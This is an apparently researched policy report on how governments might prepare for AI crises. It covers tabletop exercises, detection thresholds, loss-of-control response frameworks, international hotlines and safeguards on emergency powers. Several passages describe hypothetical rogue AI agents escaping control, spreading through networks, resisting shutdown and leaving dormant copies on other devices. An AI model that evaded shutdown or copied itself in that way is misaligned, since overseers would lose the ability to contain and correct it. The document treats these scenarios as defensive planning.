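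The officials had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis, so they spent time "debating what they were facing rather than responding to it". They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was and had to rely on its developer. National agencies could not decide what to protect first because they did not know which infrastructure was most exposed.

Participants in the exercises also found specific advice for the people and organisations most at risk more useful than a general public warning or no warning.

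*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four other RAND exercise sessions, in which participants played the US president's national security team. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer networks.

Participants wanted very different and sometimes incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought effective action might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications, and a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. They said the United States had not done the work needed to write such a plan.

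*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering an accident. Its ten exercises, with 119 participants, featured the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create. But the accident was the escape of the virus, not a fault in an AI system, and the resulting pandemic would be hard to miss.

These exercises show where informed people get stuck, but they don't measure how a real government would perform. Their designers also chose how severe each crisis was. Participants in the rogue AI sessions were pessimistic partly because, in their scenario, the agents had already spread around the world.

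### Rehearsing a slow failure

An exercise on a slow failure would need a different design, because officials invited to a crisis exercise already know that there is a crisis. Each round could represent a month, with participants given a pile of ordinary reports. In the first month, two of the 30 reports might describe problems caused by the same faulty model, one a slight rise in complaints about benefit payments and the other odd figures from a regional hospital. Each later month would bring a few more reports of such problems.

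The organisers would record how long it took someone to ask whether the reports had a common cause, and whether that person knew whom to call. Some sessions should contain no shared fault, because otherwise participants could succeed by suspecting one every time.

Agreed thresholds would help with both sudden and slow crises, but the two kinds of crisis need thresholds that measure different things. Suppose AI-enabled attacks hit five hospitals in the first week, and the number doubles each week to 10, 20 and then 40. If ministers have already agreed to act when 40 hospitals are hit in one week, they act in week four. If they instead spend the next two weeks deciding whether this is a crisis, the weekly number reaches 160.

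Suppose a fault in a benefits system wrongly cuts off 50 people a day. A threshold of 1,000 people in one day would never trigger a response, but a threshold of 5,000 people in total would trigger one on day 100, if someone has noticed the errors and is counting them. Governments therefore need thresholds for total harm as well as for harm on any one day. They could also set a time limit, so that an unexplained fault in a nationally important system goes to a minister after, say, 30 days, however small it looks.

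Thresholds can also fail. If ministers act once 40 hospitals are affected, a criminal who knows this may stop at 39, and an agency that fears blame may be slow to count them. Officials should therefore be required to respond when a threshold is reached, but free to declare a crisis earlier.

### Plans for loss of control

Several researchers have proposed plans for responding to a loss of control of an AI system, but they disagree about which events such plans should cover. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, defines loss of control as any case in which oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and potentially catastrophic consequences follow. The report found no clear thresholds for an emergency response to such an incident. A year later, European officials encountered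 the same lack of thresholds for cyberattacks.

The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and on warning signs, and that governments keep track of large supplies of computing power. It also recommends that developers practise their procedures for raising the alarm and that governments protect employees who report dangers. The report warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, so early detection matters most.

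Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead sort events by severity and how hard they are to stop. The mildest, a "deviation", does some harm but causes less economic damage than the US government's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.

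Officials can apply an existing economic threshold today, but money is an imperfect measure of harm. A model that leads to many deaths among elderly patients may do little economic damage, and that damage may be spread over years.

Stix and colleagues also propose limits that don't depend on predicting what an AI system will want or be able to do. Before using a system, an organisation would consider three things:

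- where it will work, including whether its failure could set off others
- what tools and resources it can reach
- what it may do with them without asking.

A hospital might let a scheduling agent read the staff rota but not patients' prescriptions, and require a person's approval before the agent cancels an operation. Such limits remain useful even if researchers learn to give AI systems the right goals, because a system with the right goals can still malfunction.

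Gruetzemacher's framework applies once these precautions have failed. It has three classes of measures, covering circuit breakers for accidents and escalating responses to an AI that resists.

| Class | If the AI is resisting | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch it more closely, isolate it and use other AI systems against it. | Use automatic off switches and require human approval. |
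| 1 | Shut down networks and cut off its computing power. | Order emergency shutdowns and divide up national networks. |
| 2 | Shut down power supplies and factories, despite catastrophic side effects. | Shut systems down in several countries and disconnect shared infrastructure. |

A resisting AI might leave dormant copies on other devices, so after containing it, operators have to remove those copies before they turn everything back on. Otherwise, the incident could start again.

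The framework is less convincing for slow failures. It counts gradual disempowerment as an accidental loss of control, which calls for a circuit breaker. But a circuit breaker trips when a measurement crosses a limit, and it is hard to say what to measure when people lose influence over decades. Switching off AI at that stage could also stop services that people no longer know how to run. The framework doesn't cover detection, which is the main difficulty with slow failures.

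The most drastic options would act on the whole world. Gruetzemacher cites a 2025 RAND analysis of three of them: specialised AI tools, a shutdown of the internet, and an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres could also damage the power grid and cause the kind of long blackout that other plans are meant to prevent. Backup supplies of food, medicine and power would reduce the harm from such measures, and would also help in an ordinary blackout.

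### Contacting other governments

A government may need to ask another government what is happening before it can choose a response. In RAND's rogue AI exercise, for example, the United States could have mistakenly blamed China for the attack and retaliated, when the same AI agents were harming China too.

In September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States had announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The two governments don't appear to have published which incidents the channel covers, who answers it or how quickly. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that a Council on Foreign Relations expert included dialogue with China among the priorities for Trump's AI task force.

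The British think tank Chatham House compares such channels to the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It argues that large international meetings are too slow for an emergency, though they can establish a common vocabulary beforehand. A channel designed for sudden attacks also needs adapting for slow failures. If both countries use a model that is gradually getting worse, it is more useful for technical staff to share early, uncertain warnings than for presidents to call each other.

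Chatham House also recommends drafting agreements before a crisis. Governments had a draft agreement to phase down HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, years before they were ready to adopt it in 2016. An AI agreement could settle in advance how countries will share evidence or send technical teams, and leave some terms open until they know what has happened. Teams from allied countries' AI safety institutes are the most realistic starting point, because these institutes already test models together.

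### Are these plans too speculative, or too dangerous?

One objection is that governments would be spending money on events that may never happen. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping human control, and researchers disagree about what loss of control means. Stix and colleagues themselves worry that vague definitions will lead to false alarms and make the public dismiss the subject.

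The best reply is that many of the preparations would be useful anyway. Backup communications, tested fallbacks and limits on what agents can do would also help with a faulty update or a storm. This doesn't apply to plans to shut down the internet or the power grid, which have few other uses. Smith and colleagues add that policy on very advanced AI will probably develop in response to crises, so governments should prepare options even though they can't predict the details.

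Those plans also raise a problem with the rule for stopping a failing system. A shutdown might not work, so the rule now needs the chance that it does, s, as well as the chance that the threat is real, p. With H as the harm from the threat and C as the harm from the shutdown, acting is better on average when

p × s × H > C.

Suppose an uncontrolled AI would kill a billion people, a shutdown has a 10% chance of stopping it, and the shutdown itself would kill a million. A government should then order the shutdown if the threat is more than 1% likely to be real. If better preparation reduces deaths from the shutdown to 100,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. At that threshold, a government would be justified in killing 100,000 people even though the alarm would be false 999 times in 1,000.

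Nobody can estimate the chance of a new kind of disaster that precisely. When the possible harm is enormous, the formula can justify almost any action on very weak evidence. Officials therefore need to check the alarm independently and try cheaper measures first when time allows.

The other serious objection is that a government could abuse emergency powers. A power to demand data from AI companies could expose journalists' sources, and a power to restrict a service could silence critics shortly before an election. A slow failure makes this more dangerous because it has no clear start, so it may also be hard to tell when the emergency is over.

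Chatham House proposes that emergency powers apply only under conditions set in advance, with courts limiting them and the public able to see how officials use them. Governments could then demand data quickly on reasonable grounds and temporarily restrict an AI system, without suspending democratic accountability. An automatic expiry date would also help, because ministers would have to justify the powers again to keep them.

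Written limits work only if officials respect them. In the Robodebt case, one official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, whose office was supposed to check the scheme. A court or parliament that reviews emergency powers therefore needs its own technical experts and direct access to the evidence.

A government might also fail to use its powers when it should. In the European exercises, ministers had funded the company whose model was causing the trouble. The body that can declare an emergency should therefore be separate from the one that promotes the national AI industry.
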